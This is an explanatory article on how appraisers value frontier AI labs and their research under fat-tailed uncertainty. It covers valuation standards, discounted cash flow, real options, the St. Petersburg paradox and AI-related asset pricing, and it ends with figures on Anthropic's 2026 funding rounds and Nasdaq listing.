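# Valuing frontier AI labs and their research when the outcome may be enormous or nothing

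## What an appraiser is asked to find, and three ways of finding it

Valuing a frontier AI lab means setting a single price, as of a single date, on a company that may end up worth trillions of dollars or almost nothing. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable AI models. In February 2026, investors put $30 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced another $65 billion investment at a valuation of $965 billion. Both are post-money valuations, which multiply the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares after the funding round. The May investors bought roughly 7% of the company, and the valuation applies the price they paid per share to the other 93%.

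An investor who distrusts such a number can decline to invest, but a tax office assessing a gift of shares, a court awarding damages, or a charity selling its stake has to settle on a single figure and defend it.

An appraiser may be pricing a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that in effect are the model, or the code and know-how behind them. A buyer can't own a research team but can hire one, and investors pay for what a team might produce. In *Valuing risk and uncertainty in the AI sector*, the valuation expert Lilleyman cites AMI Labs, a Paris start-up with 12 employees and no product, which raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Contracts for computing power are assets too, and Anthropic has agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity with Amazon and another five with Google and Broadcom. An appraiser may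 also be pricing shares in the company or contractual claims on its future profit, some capped and some not. These assets are usually worth more together, since weights are of little use to a buyer with no chips to run them on.

### Fair market value, fair value and value to one owner

US tax law requires appraisers to find fair market value, which is the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if both were reasonably informed and neither were forced to deal. The standard statement of this definition is the IRS's *Revenue Ruling 59-60* (1959), which explains how to value shares in companies with few owners for estate and gift taxes. The buyer and seller are imaginary, so it doesn't matter whether the real owner is desperate for cash or would never sell at any price.

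Outside the tax system, many appraisers follow the rules of the non-profit International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC). Its *International Valuation Standards* (2024) defines market value in nearly the same way, and excludes "any element of value available only to a specific owner or purchaser". This edition took effect on 31 January 2025 and is still in force. IVSC's *IVS Exposure Draft for Consultation 2026* (2026) schedules the next edition for January 2027, to apply from January 2028.

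Accountants use fair value, which the US rule, ASC 820, defines as the price a holder would receive for an asset in an orderly sale between market participants on the measurement date. This is similar to fair market value but comes with detailed rules, including a ranking of evidence reprinted in Deloitte's *10.5 Fair Value Hierarchy*. Level 1 is a quoted price for the identical asset in an active market. Level 2 is other evidence that outsiders can observe, and Level 3 is evidence they cannot observe, such as a company's own forecasts. The weakest input that matters to the result determines the level of the whole valuation, so one important Level 3 input puts an otherwise well-documented figure in Level 3.

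Fair value can substantially change an owner's profits without any sale. Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic, booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its stake in the first quarter of 2026, and Fortune (2026) attributed $12.3 billion of that to marking up the stake after the February round. Anthropic's shares have also had a quoted price since November 2026. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that they closed at just over $97 on the first day.

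The last of these standards, which the IVSC calls investment value or worth, is the value of an asset to one particular owner given that owner's plans, without assuming a hypothetical sale.

A hypothetical stake shows how much these can differ without any of them being wrong. A holder owns ten million shares in a newly listed lab, quoted at $100 each, and has promised the underwriters not to sell for six months. If the holder is an ordinary company, it must carry the shares at the full $1 billion, because US accounting rules treat such a promise as a characteristic of the holder, not of the share, as Grant Thornton explains. An appraiser looking for fair market value may instead ask what a willing buyer would pay for shares bound by that promise, and settle on $900 million. If the holder is a cloud company that expects the stake to help it keep the lab as a customer, and keeping that business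 is worth $300 million to it, then the stake is worth $1.3 billion to that company.

Even the accounting answer depends on who holds the shares. In September 2026 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the US rules, told investment companies to take a discount for such promises, the opposite of what everyone else must do. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the board was responding to complaints that the old figures did not reflect how market participants would value locked-up shares. The change is mandatory for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2027, but investment companies may adopt it now. Until then, two funds can report different fair values for the same share on the same day if only one has adopted the change.

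### The valuation date, control and the right to sell

Every valuation applies to a specific date. The IRS called the valuation of securities "a prophesy as to the future" and said it must be based on the facts available at the date of appraisal. This rule against hindsight matters most in court, where that date may be years in the past.

Suppose a court in 2028 has to value Anthropic shares as of 31 March 2026. Lilleyman's test is what was "known or knowable" on that date, so the appraiser can't simply use the $965 billion round in May. But if sales were already climbing in March, that counts, because a reasonably informed buyer would have seen it. Experts can still argue over whether anyone was already discussing the next round in March, and how much a buyer would have learned of it. Such disputes matter a lot in AI, because a model that led the field on the valuation date may be out of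 date by the time the expert writes the report.

The size of the holding also matters, because whoever controls a company can change its managers, sell it or redirect its cash. Buyers will often pay extra per share for that power, and this extra is called the control premium. Appraisers commonly estimate it by comparing what acquirers paid for listed companies with the share price just before news of the deal came out. The IVSC adds that control is worth paying for only so far as it would bring the owner more money or less risk. At some AI companies, a large stake does not bring control. After SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, Elon Musk held about 41% of the economic interest and 82.4% of the votes, according to Lilleyman, so an outsider could buy more than half of the economic interest without gaining control.

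A discount for lack of marketability lowers the value of a share that is hard to sell. A share that its owner can sell in seconds is worth more than an identical one that takes months to sell, and appraisers estimate the gap from option-pricing models, from the prices of restricted and unrestricted shares in the same company, or from prices before and after a stock market listing. The discount applies only if the value was based on the prices of assets that are easier to sell than the one being appraised. For example, a 2% stake in a private lab is worth $2 billion if the lab is valued at the $100 billion implied by its last funding round. The investors in that round were buying unlisted minority shares, so their price already allows for the difficulty of selling, and an appraiser who takes another 20% off the $2 billion deducts for it twice. The deduction would be fair if the $2 billion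 had come from the prices of listed companies.

### The income approach

Appraisers sort their methods into three families. The income approach starts from the money an asset will bring in, and its main tool is discounted cash flow, or DCF:

V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here C is the cash expected in each year, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors demand for waiting and for bearing risk. Suppose a licence to use a model will bring in $100 million after one year and $121 million after two, and r is 10%. The first payment is worth 100/1.1, or $90.9 million, today. The second is worth 121/1.21, or $100 million, so the licence is worth $190.9 million.

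A company does not stop after two years, so the appraiser adds a terminal value to cover everything beyond the forecast. If cash grows at a steady rate g from then on, the terminal value at the end of year two is the third year's cash divided by (r − g). With growth of 3%, the asset in the example is worth about $1,662 million, and almost nine-tenths of that is terminal value. The growth rate is a guess about the distant future, and raising it to 5% increases the asset's value by 38%, to $2,291 million.

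Valuations of real labs are just as sensitive to their assumptions. PitchBook (2026) calculated that to justify a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. If the margin was below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of fair value fell by 70% to 81%. The formula itself is uncontroversial, and it is useful in a dispute because the expert has to state each of these assumptions, so the other side can challenge them.

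A DCF can adjust for risk in either the cash flows or the discount rate. The accounting rule reprinted in Deloitte's *10.3 Valuation Techniques* gives the example of an asset with expected cash of $780 in one year, a risk-free interest rate of 5% and a risk premium of 3%. Discounting $780 at 8% gives $722. Subtracting $22 from the cash for risk and discounting the remaining $758 at 5% also gives $722.

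A common error is to count the risk of failure twice, once in the cash forecast and again in the discount rate. Suppose a project will pay $1,000 million next year if it works and nothing if it fails, with even odds. The expected cash is $500 million, worth about $455 million today at a 10% discount rate. An appraiser who then raises the rate to 40% because the project might fail gets $357 million, even though the forecast had already halved the cash for that reason. Lilleyman advises using the discount rate for risks that affect the whole economy or sector, and putting a single company's troubles, including outright failure, into the cash forecast. Investors can spread company-specific risks across many holdings, so in standard finance theory they earn no extra return for bearing them.

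Plain DCF assumes that the company carries out its plan whatever happens. Often the company can wait, and drop the plan if things go badly. The right to go ahead, without the obligation to do so, is a real option, and a one-step example is enough to show how to price it.

A lab can choose in a year whether to spend $100 million to launch a product. A business just like the finished product sells for $100 million today and will be worth either $150 million or $70 million in a year. The interest rate is 5%. A firm commitment to launch is worth $4.8 million, which is $100 million minus the $95.2 million present value of the spending. The right to choose is worth more, because the lab will launch only in the good case, gaining $50 million, and will otherwise spend nothing and gain nothing.

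An appraiser can work out how much more by copying the option's payoff. A buyer could pay $62.5 million for 62.5% of the similar business, borrowing $41.7 million of that. After a year the buyer would owe $43.75 million. In the good case the holding would be worth $93.75 million, leaving $50 million after repaying the loan. In the bad case it would be worth $43.75 million, leaving nothing. The copy costs $20.8 million, so the option is worth $20.8 million too, and the appraiser can find this value without estimating how likely the good case is.

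If the two possible values are $200 million and $20 million instead, the same right is worth $45 million. A wider spread makes an option more valuable because the holder can take the gains and refuse the losses. The method's weak point is its reliance on a similar business. Shares in an established industry may provide one, but it is hard to think of anything on sale whose price rises and falls with one lab's unfinished research.

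### The market approach

The market approach estimates value from what buyers have paid for similar things. To compare companies of different sizes, appraisers divide price by a measure of scale, usually revenue for fast-growing companies. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, its latest pace of sales projected over a full year, was $14 billion at the February round and above $47 billion in May. Investors paid about 27 times revenue in February. By May the company's price had risen to two and a half times its February level, but revenue had grown faster, so investors paid only about 20.5 times revenue. A rival with $10 billion of revenue would be worth about $270 billion at the February multiple and $205 billion at the May multiple.

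A multiple is quick to apply and uses prices that investors have actually paid, but it assumes that the lab and its rival have the same prospects, which is the very thing in doubt. The IVSC prefers several transactions to one, recent ones to old ones, and deals between unrelated parties. Frontier labs have had few transactions of any kind. The most comparable listed companies include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but they earn money from many other businesses, and they also invest in the labs and sell them computing power. Anthropic committed in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over a decade, while Amazon enlarged its investment. Lilleyman asks what the revenue and margins on each side would look like without the relationship, and an appraiser who takes a multiple from these companies has to answer that question.

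The approaches can give very different values. SpaceX listed at an implied $1.77 trillion when the research firm Morningstar put its fair value at about $780 billion. Both the IRS and the IVSC rule out simply averaging such figures, since averaging a good estimate with a bad one gives a worse result than using the good one alone. The appraiser has to find out why the figures differ and decide which method has better evidence.

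### The cost approach, and why training costs mislead

The cost approach assumes that a sensible buyer pays no more for an asset than an equally useful one would cost. The appraiser estimates what a replacement would cost now and subtracts an amount for wear and obsolescence. This suits assets such as warehouses. The IVSC gives the approach significant weight where buyers could recreate the asset without legal obstacles, and quickly enough that they would not pay much extra to have it immediately.

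The cost approach fits a trained model badly. It uses the cost of replacing the model today rather than what the lab spent. Suppose a lab spent $1 billion on a model, and a year later better chips and methods let a rival train an equal one for $200 million. The cost approach then gives a value of at most $200 million. A free model of the same quality would lower the figure further, and Lilleyman notes that such releases periodically reset what people assume a proprietary model is worth.

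Cost can also understate value, since a cheap experiment may turn up a technique worth billions. A failed training run, meanwhile, can cost as much as a successful one. If no rival can build an equal model within the next year at any price, replacement cost doesn't usefully limit what a buyer would pay for the year's lead. Cost is most useful for valuing the parts of a lab that anyone could buy again, such as its chips and buildings.

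### Mean, median and most likely outcome

All of these methods need some view of the future, and for an AI lab, how that view is summarized matters a great deal. Suppose a lab has a hundred equally likely futures. It ends up worth nothing in 40 of them, $20 billion in 35, $100 billion in 20, and $2 trillion in 5. The most likely outcome is zero. The median, the middle value when the futures are ranked, is $20 billion. The mean, the total divided by a hundred, is $127 billion.

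This distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that rare, very large outcomes account for much of the average. The three summaries differ by more than $100 billion here, whereas for a product with steady sales they are close together and it hardly matters which one an appraiser picks.

Appraisers' terms make it easy to confuse the most probable price with the value in the most probable future. The IVSC describes market value as the most probable price, meaning the price a sale would most probably fetch, and buyers who take the five good futures seriously will pay for them. Under the standards, an appraiser may also build a DCF on either the single most likely set of cash flows or the probability-weighted average of all of them. For this lab, the most likely forecast gives zero at any discount rate. The average gives $127 billion before discounting, of which $100 billion comes from five futures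 in a hundred. If an appraiser thinks only three of those five turn out well and the other two end in nothing, the average falls by $40 billion.

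## What a small chance of an enormous payoff does to a valuation

Suppose a hypothetical lab has an 80% chance of being worth nothing in eight years, a 19% chance of being worth $500 billion and a 1% chance of being worth $50 trillion. Its median value is zero, but its mean value is $595 billion. The 1% chance of $50 trillion contributes $500 billion of that mean, or 84%, and the 19% chance of $500 billion contributes the other $95 billion.

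Suppose a second appraiser gives the top outcome only a 0.5% chance and adds the other 0.5% to failure. The mean drops to $345 billion. Nothing in the lab's record can settle the disagreement, and waiting eight years would hardly help, because the first appraiser sees a 99% chance that the lab won't be worth $50 trillion by then and the second sees a 99.5% chance.

The two appraisers can at least argue about the probabilities behind the 1%. Under Lilleyman, each scenario in a valuation should rest on identifiable facts about the business and its market. The first appraiser might see a 10% chance that AI takes over most office work within eight years, a 20% chance that this lab then leads the field, and a 50% chance that it keeps most of the profit, which multiply to 1%. Each estimate is still a judgement, and cutting the 20% to 10% halves the 1%, but a court can hear evidence on how strong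 the lab's rivals are.

### Counting failure once

At a discount rate of 12% a year, a dollar due in eight years is worth about 40 cents now, so the mean of $595 billion is worth about $240 billion today. A venture investor might value the same lab by treating the $500 billion outcome alone as the plan and discounting it at 40% a year. That gives about $34 billion, a seventh as much.

The 40% discount rate includes an allowance for the chance of failure, on top of compensation for waiting and ordinary risk. An investor who forecasts only success needs a very high return from the companies that succeed to make up for those that fail. Over eight years, (1.12/1.40)⁸ is about 0.17, so discounting at 40% gives about the same value as discounting at 12% and assuming a 17% chance of success.

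That is close to the 19% in the original forecast, and the shortcut values the middle outcome fairly accurately, at $34 billion instead of $38 billion. The investor left out the $50 trillion outcome, which adds $202 billion to today's value and accounts for almost all of the gap.

Combining the two methods counts the risk of failure twice. Discounting the $595 billion at 40% gives about $40 billion. But the $595 billion already allows for an 80% chance of failure, and the 40% rate adds another 83% chance of failure. The result therefore assumes the lab has only a 3.4% chance of any success.

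A high discount rate also implies that the risk of failure is the same every year. Over sixteen years, the implied chance of success falls from 17% to less than 3%. A lab that survives its first few years may be much safer than that, and an appraiser can only show this by putting the probabilities in the forecast.

### Why a few past sales reveal little

An appraiser who distrusts such forecasts may prefer to average what buyers have paid for similar companies. This works badly when the prices are fat-tailed. The standard example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, which roughly describes such things as large fortunes and the sizes of cities. The chance that an outcome exceeds x is

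P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

where m is the smallest possible outcome and a, the tail index, determines how quickly large outcomes become rare. The mean is a × m/(a − 1), but only if a is greater than 1. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite. The top 1% of outcomes holds 0.01^(1 − 1/a) of the total.

| Tail index | Median, if the minimum is $1 billion | Mean | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.3 billion | $1.5 billion | 5% |
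| 1.5 | $1.6 billion | $3 billion | 22% |
| 1.2 | $1.8 billion | $6 billion | 46% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 billion | $11 billion | 66% |

The median barely moves down the table while the mean rises sevenfold.

Suppose the prices of AI start-ups follow this distribution with an index of 1.2, so the true average is $6 billion, and an appraiser finds ten past sales. There is a 90% chance that none of the ten is in the top 1% of prices, and the other 99% average only $3.2 billion. In the other 10% of cases, at least one of the ten sold for $46 billion or more, which alone adds at least $4.6 billion to the appraiser's average. So the appraiser's average will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

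Collecting more sales helps, but slowly. When the variance is finite, four times as many observations halve the typical error. With a tail index of 1.2, halving it takes about 64 times as many. Estimating the index first doesn't solve this, because an estimate from ten sales has a standard error of nearly 0.4. The estimate could easily be 1.6, which implies a mean of $2.7 billion, or 0.9, which implies an infinite mean.

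A recent price for a lab's own shares is better evidence of its value than an average across other companies, because the buyers were already weighing that lab's whole range of possible outcomes.

### Growth formulas that run to infinity

Economists noticed long ago that ordinary valuation formulas fail for companies with very large prospects. They illustrated this with a coin game that Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713, now called the St. Petersburg paradox. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Paul has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4 and a 1/8 chance of $8, and each of these adds $1 to the expected payoff. There is no limit to the number of tosses, so the expected payoff is infinite. Yet people typically offer between $2 and $25 to play, according to *The St. Petersburg Paradox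 and Capital Asset Pricing* (Eisdorfer and Giaccotto, 2014).

The economist David Durand connected this game to growth stocks in 1957. In his version, the coin is biased so that tails comes up with probability 1/(1 + r), where r is the discount rate. Paul collects a dividend after every tails, each one larger than the last by a growth rate g, until heads ends the game. His chance of still playing after t tosses is 1/(1 + r)^t, which is exactly the factor by which a DCF reduces a payment due in t years. The game is therefore worth the same as the share:

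V = D/(r − g)

Under the terminal value formula, a share with a first dividend of $1 and a discount rate of 10% is worth $20 if dividends grow 5% a year forever, $100 if they grow 9%, and $1,000 if they grow 9.9%. The value becomes infinite at 10%.

Durand (1957), in *Some Problems of Growth and Appreciation*, wrote that this casts considerable doubt on using the formula for fast-growing companies. His article on the paradox was even more pessimistic, concluding that the problem "offers no great hope of a satisfactory solution." The investor Benjamin Graham quoted that conclusion in an essay on appraising growth stocks published two months later (Graham, 1957).

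Eisdorfer and Giaccotto are more hopeful. They argue that the paradox arises because the formula assumes constant growth forever, whereas success attracts competitors, who slow a company's growth towards that of the whole economy. In their model, the value is finite whatever the initial growth rate, as long as the long-run rate is low enough.

For example, suppose the cash a lab generates each year grows by 60% a year for five years and 3% a year after that. At a discount rate of 12%, the lab's value is finite, at about 76 times its first year's cash, even though its early growth is five times the discount rate. Raising the early growth to 61% adds 3% to the value, while raising the long-run growth to 4% adds 11%. An appraiser's assumption about growth in the decades after the boom therefore matters more than the assumption about growth during it.

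Uncertainty about a company's growth rate raises its value, even when the average expected rate stays the same. Suppose the discount rate is 12% and a company will grow at either 2% or 10% forever, with even odds. Its value is either 10 or 50 times its dividend, which averages to 30. A company certain to grow at 6% is worth only about 17 times its dividend. The average is higher under uncertainty because value rises faster as the growth rate gets closer to the discount rate.

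Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, used uncertainty about growth to defend the prices of technology shares at their peak in March 2000, after critics had said that internet companies would need implausible growth to justify their prices. In their example, a share costs 50 times its dividend when the discount rate is 20%. If investors know the growth rate, it has to be 18% to justify that price, but if they are unsure of it, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, an average of 13.06% is enough.

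However, the example's result depends heavily on the highest growth rates. Growth is equally likely to take any value in a range that runs up to 19.99%, just below the discount rate, where the formula gives a price of more than 7,000 times the dividend. The top tenth of the range accounts for about two-thirds of the share's value. As in Durand's problem, the price would be infinite if growth reached the discount rate.

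Pastor and Veronesi's main result comes from their full model rather than that formula. In the full model, competition can arrive suddenly and wipe out a company's excess profits. They use it to calculate how much uncertainty would justify Nasdaq prices, and they call that amount high but plausible because it also fits the daily swings in the share prices. The prices could therefore have been rational, but this doesn't establish that investors were reasoning this way. *The St. Petersburg paradox and the crash of high-tech stocks in 2000*, by Székely and Richards, applies Durand's warning to the same episode.

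An appraiser can't treat a later fall in price as proof that the earlier price was wrong, either. In the 50-times example, once growth becomes known, six companies in seven turn out to be worth less than 50 times their dividend, even though 50 was the right price for all of them beforehand. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that the price-to-earnings ratios of AI shares should fall as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer.

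### What a dollar is worth where it arrives

A payout is worth more to a buyer in a future where the buyer is poor than in one where everyone is rich, which the calculations so far have ignored. To account for this, economists price an asset by multiplying each future's probability by the payoff and by the value of an extra dollar in that future.

How much an extra dollar is worth to buyers in the top outcome can greatly raise or lower the invented lab's value. That outcome contributes $202 billion today. If buyers will be ten times richer in that future and an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to them, the contribution falls to $20 billion. If AI has halved their income and an extra dollar is worth twice as much, it rises to $404 billion. These figures are rough because a full model would derive the 12% discount rate from the same considerations.

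In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman applied this reasoning to climate catastrophe in what he called the dismal theorem. In a simplified example, suppose people's spending power will fall to a half with probability 1/2, a quarter with probability 1/4, an eighth with probability 1/8, and so on, and a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half as much to spend. The average worth of a future dollar is then (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) and so on. Each term equals 1, so the total is infinite, as in the Petersburg sum, and no price would be too high for a guaranteed dollar in that future. In Weitzman's general theorem, the fat tail comes from having to estimate the danger from limited data.

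William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. In particular, the worth of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as people approach having nothing. Robert Pindyck showed that if that worth has a ceiling, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify paying more for protection than a thin one. In the simplified example, the sum comes to 11 if spending power can't fall below about a thousandth of today's level, and 21 if the floor is a millionth. Weitzman accepted that some limit was needed but pointed out that the answer then depends on where the analyst sets it.

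Weitzman's problem concerns people becoming very poor, whereas the lab's tail is a company becoming very valuable. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, connects the two by modeling investors who buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking their income. Chen wrote the specification and the tests, and says that a loop of AI agents generated the paper apart from the preface and most of an appendix. He also says that one proposition, about households wanting to block AI, is wrong as written. The model's share prices don't depend on that proposition.

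In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household ends up 25% poorer. With the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. AI companies' dividends also rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise by only a fifth, so AI shares pay most when the household most needs the money.

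If the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.1%, AI shares cost 10.4 times their dividends and other shares 9.8 times. If the chance is 1%, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3, which makes AI shares about twice as expensive as other shares relative to their dividends. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the 26.5 falls to 20.5, because in those cases nobody is left to receive the dividends.

The result holds only if buyers can't insure themselves in some other way. In the model, founders and early investors hold much of the AI wealth privately, and households can't buy it. The typical buyer of AI shares must also be someone AI would make poorer, because a buyer who is already rich in AI holdings has little need for the insurance. But where many possible buyers want the insurance, an appraiser can properly include its value in fair market value, since the benefit isn't specific to one owner.

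Chen's model can also produce infinite prices. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share shrinks so much that its own consumption halves, no finite price balances the market. As with Durand's formula, an infinite price is better read as a sign that the formula doesn't work under these assumptions than as an estimate of what anyone would pay.

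The interest rate may change too. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard equation:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to let their spending vary over time. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate to get them to lend. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction also raises the rate, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money.

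A constant 12% discount rate may not suit the top outcome, which supplies most of the invented lab's value. If the economy in that outcome starts growing by 30% a year in the sixth year, and the appraiser uses a 31% discount rate for the last three years, the outcome's contribution falls from $202 billion to $126 billion. The whole lab is then worth about $165 billion instead of $240 billion.

For shares in general, faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them. Putting the interest rate equation into Durand's formula shows which effect wins. If σ is 0.5, a share that pays out in line with the economy is worth 50 times its dividend when growth is 1% and only about 3 times when growth is 30%. If σ is 1, growth makes no difference. If σ is above 1, growth raises the price. (One sentence in the 2023 draft has this the wrong way round.)

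Estimates of σ vary. Chow and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.1, which would make share prices fall steeply on news of faster growth. In their own data, which cover interest rates and growth forecasts in up to 89 countries, real rates rise by roughly half a percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. Taken at face value, that implies a σ of almost 2. But the forecasts explain at most a tenth of the changes in rates, and none of them predicted growth of 30%.

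Interest rates might not rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing, and Chow and colleagues concede that a stream of new products could keep people eager for more money however rich they become. The economist Caleb Maresca has reached different answers with different models. His *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) finds that rates rise well before the technology arrives if a household's wealth at that moment determines how much AI labour it controls. In his newer model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

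At a discount rate of 20%, the hypothetical lab would be worth $138 billion. But shares in a lab that does well when workers do badly might warrant a lower rate than other shares, for the reason Chen gives. Appraisers can't yet determine from theory which correction to make.

Chow and colleagues suggest watching long-term interest rates to see whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. That may work for an event that investors think is likely, but it can't confirm or rule out a 1% chance. Even if a dollar would be worthless in that future, the average worth of a dollar in eight years falls by only 1%, which adds about an eighth of a percentage point to the yearly interest rate. Bond yields move by that much for many other reasons. So low interest rates are no evidence against the invented lab's small chance of an enormous payoff, even though that chance makes up 84% of the lab's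 expected value.

### What can keep the money from the owners

The $50 trillion is what the lab would be worth if its owners kept everything, and several things could stop them.

Competition is the most ordinary limit on the payoff. If investors pay 25 times earnings, a hypothetical lab worth $50 trillion would have to earn $2 trillion a year. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, discusses a best case in an interview published as Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*. In that case, the whole market for AI products is worth $10 trillion a year, with gross margins of 40%. All companies together would make $4 trillion in gross profit, before research spending and taxes, and the lab would need half that amount as net profit. In a $3 trillion market with 20% margins, all companies together would make only $600 billion in gross profit.

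Damodaran also warns of a "big market delusion", in which overconfident founders and investors each price a company as a likely winner. If investors give each of ten labs a 20% chance of becoming the only winner, the probabilities add up to 200%, so at least some of the prices must be too high. An appraiser can check for this by applying the same reasoning to the lab's rivals. Developers already compete on price. Lilleyman reports that some Chinese developers charge $2 to $3 for an amount of model output that costs about $15 from leading American ones.

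AI may also shrink its largest potential markets by putting customers out of work. Damodaran points out that AI sales would be largest if AI replaced people instead of serving as a tool for them, and asks where those people would then get the income to buy anything. The households in Chen's model want AI shares because they could lose that income, so mass unemployment could shrink the payoff while making each dollar of it more valuable to them.

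Governments and the labs themselves can limit what investors receive. Chow and colleagues note that a state might nationalize a company that developed such powerful technology. A lab may also have promised to cap its investors' profits or to give away everything above a threshold. In Chen's model, if the government taxes AI owners and gives the money to households, households pay less for AI shares even before any tax is due, because they have less need for the shares as insurance.

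All of these matter much more to the lab's value than their effect on the typical outcome would suggest, because they apply in the future that supplies most of the average:

| What happens in the $50 trillion future | Mean in eight years | Value today at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| The owners keep everything | $595 billion | $240 billion |
| The government takes half of everything above $500 billion | $348 billion | $140 billion |
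| Four labs share the $50 trillion equally | $220 billion | $89 billion |
| A profit cap limits the owners to $1 trillion | $105 billion | $42 billion |
| The owners collect nothing | $95 billion | $38 billion |

A profit cap that takes effect in only 1 future out of 100 removes more than four-fifths of the value. The appraiser must again avoid deducting for the same risk twice. If the 1% probability already includes a 50% chance that the lab keeps most of its profit, it already accounts for at least part of the risk of losing that profit to rivals or the state.

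John Maynard Keynes gave several reasons for not wanting to be Paul in the coin game, which is in the last row of the table. They included that Peter might not pay and that Paul wouldn't know what to do with so much money, as quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Is valuing SaaS stocks a special form of the Petersburg Paradox?*. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley thought the doubt about payment was enough alone. In *The Petersburg Paradox* (1972), he argues that no rational person would believe in the payoff, so the game doesn't discredit valuing things by their expected payoff.

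A limit on what Peter can pay makes the game's value finite and small. If he has $1 million, the game is worth about $21 to Paul, which is within the range people offer. If he has $50 trillion, it is worth about $46. The invented lab's top outcome was already finite, and its 1% chance of reaching it is far greater than Paul's chance of a comparable prize. Doubts about collecting the money therefore reduce the lab's value roughly in proportion. If a buyer thinks shares will still be worth something in only half of the $50 trillion outcomes, the lab is worth $139 billion today, the same as if its chance of success were 0.5%.

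## Anthropic's path to a stock market price, 2026

In 2026, investors backed valuations of Anthropic with their own money several times as the company moved from private funding rounds to the Nasdaq stock exchange. The rounds valued it at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially sent US regulators a draft prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. It hadn't yet set a price for the shares.

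In August, Wang quoted an investor who thought Anthropic could get a $2 trillion valuation but wondered whether the price would last (*Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*). Dina (2026) reported that investors were still hearing figures close to $2 trillion around the end of September (*Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*).

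Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, but growth then slowed. On 14 October, the company told prospective buyers that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. Some of them began weighing a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $102b in first half of 2026* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. Growth of 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

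On 10 November, Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, and the following week it sold shares at $83. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the amount raised at a record $81.3 billion, while Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026) put it at $119.5 billion. The two figures are consistent if the larger one includes the extra 15% of shares that the underwriting banks could buy and a separate private sale of $26 billion.

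The buyers in that private sale included Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft. Several supply Anthropic with chips or computing power and may have paid partly for that relationship, so the public sale is better evidence of market value.

### One offer, reported as $1.0 trillion and $1.4 trillion

Dina reports that the offer of $78 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, or closer to $1 trillion without stock options and restricted shares. The lower figure counts only shares outstanding, which people already own. The higher, fully diluted figure also counts shares the company may have to hand over later, mostly to staff. Dividing each total by $78 gives about 13 billion shares outstanding and 18 billion fully diluted.

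Reporters kept using both share counts. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) valued the company at more than $2 trillion when the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. They closed that day at $97.17, according to *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026), and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) used the lower count. The share price had fallen 13% since the open, but a reader comparing the two valuations would think the company had lost more than a third of its value.

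The table uses both counts throughout. The count of 13.2 billion shares outstanding comes from *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 that gave a market value of $1.57 trillion at $118.86 a share.

| 2026 | Share price | Value of 13.2 billion shares outstanding | Value of 18 billion fully diluted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the range, 10 November | $78.00 | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
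| IPO price | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
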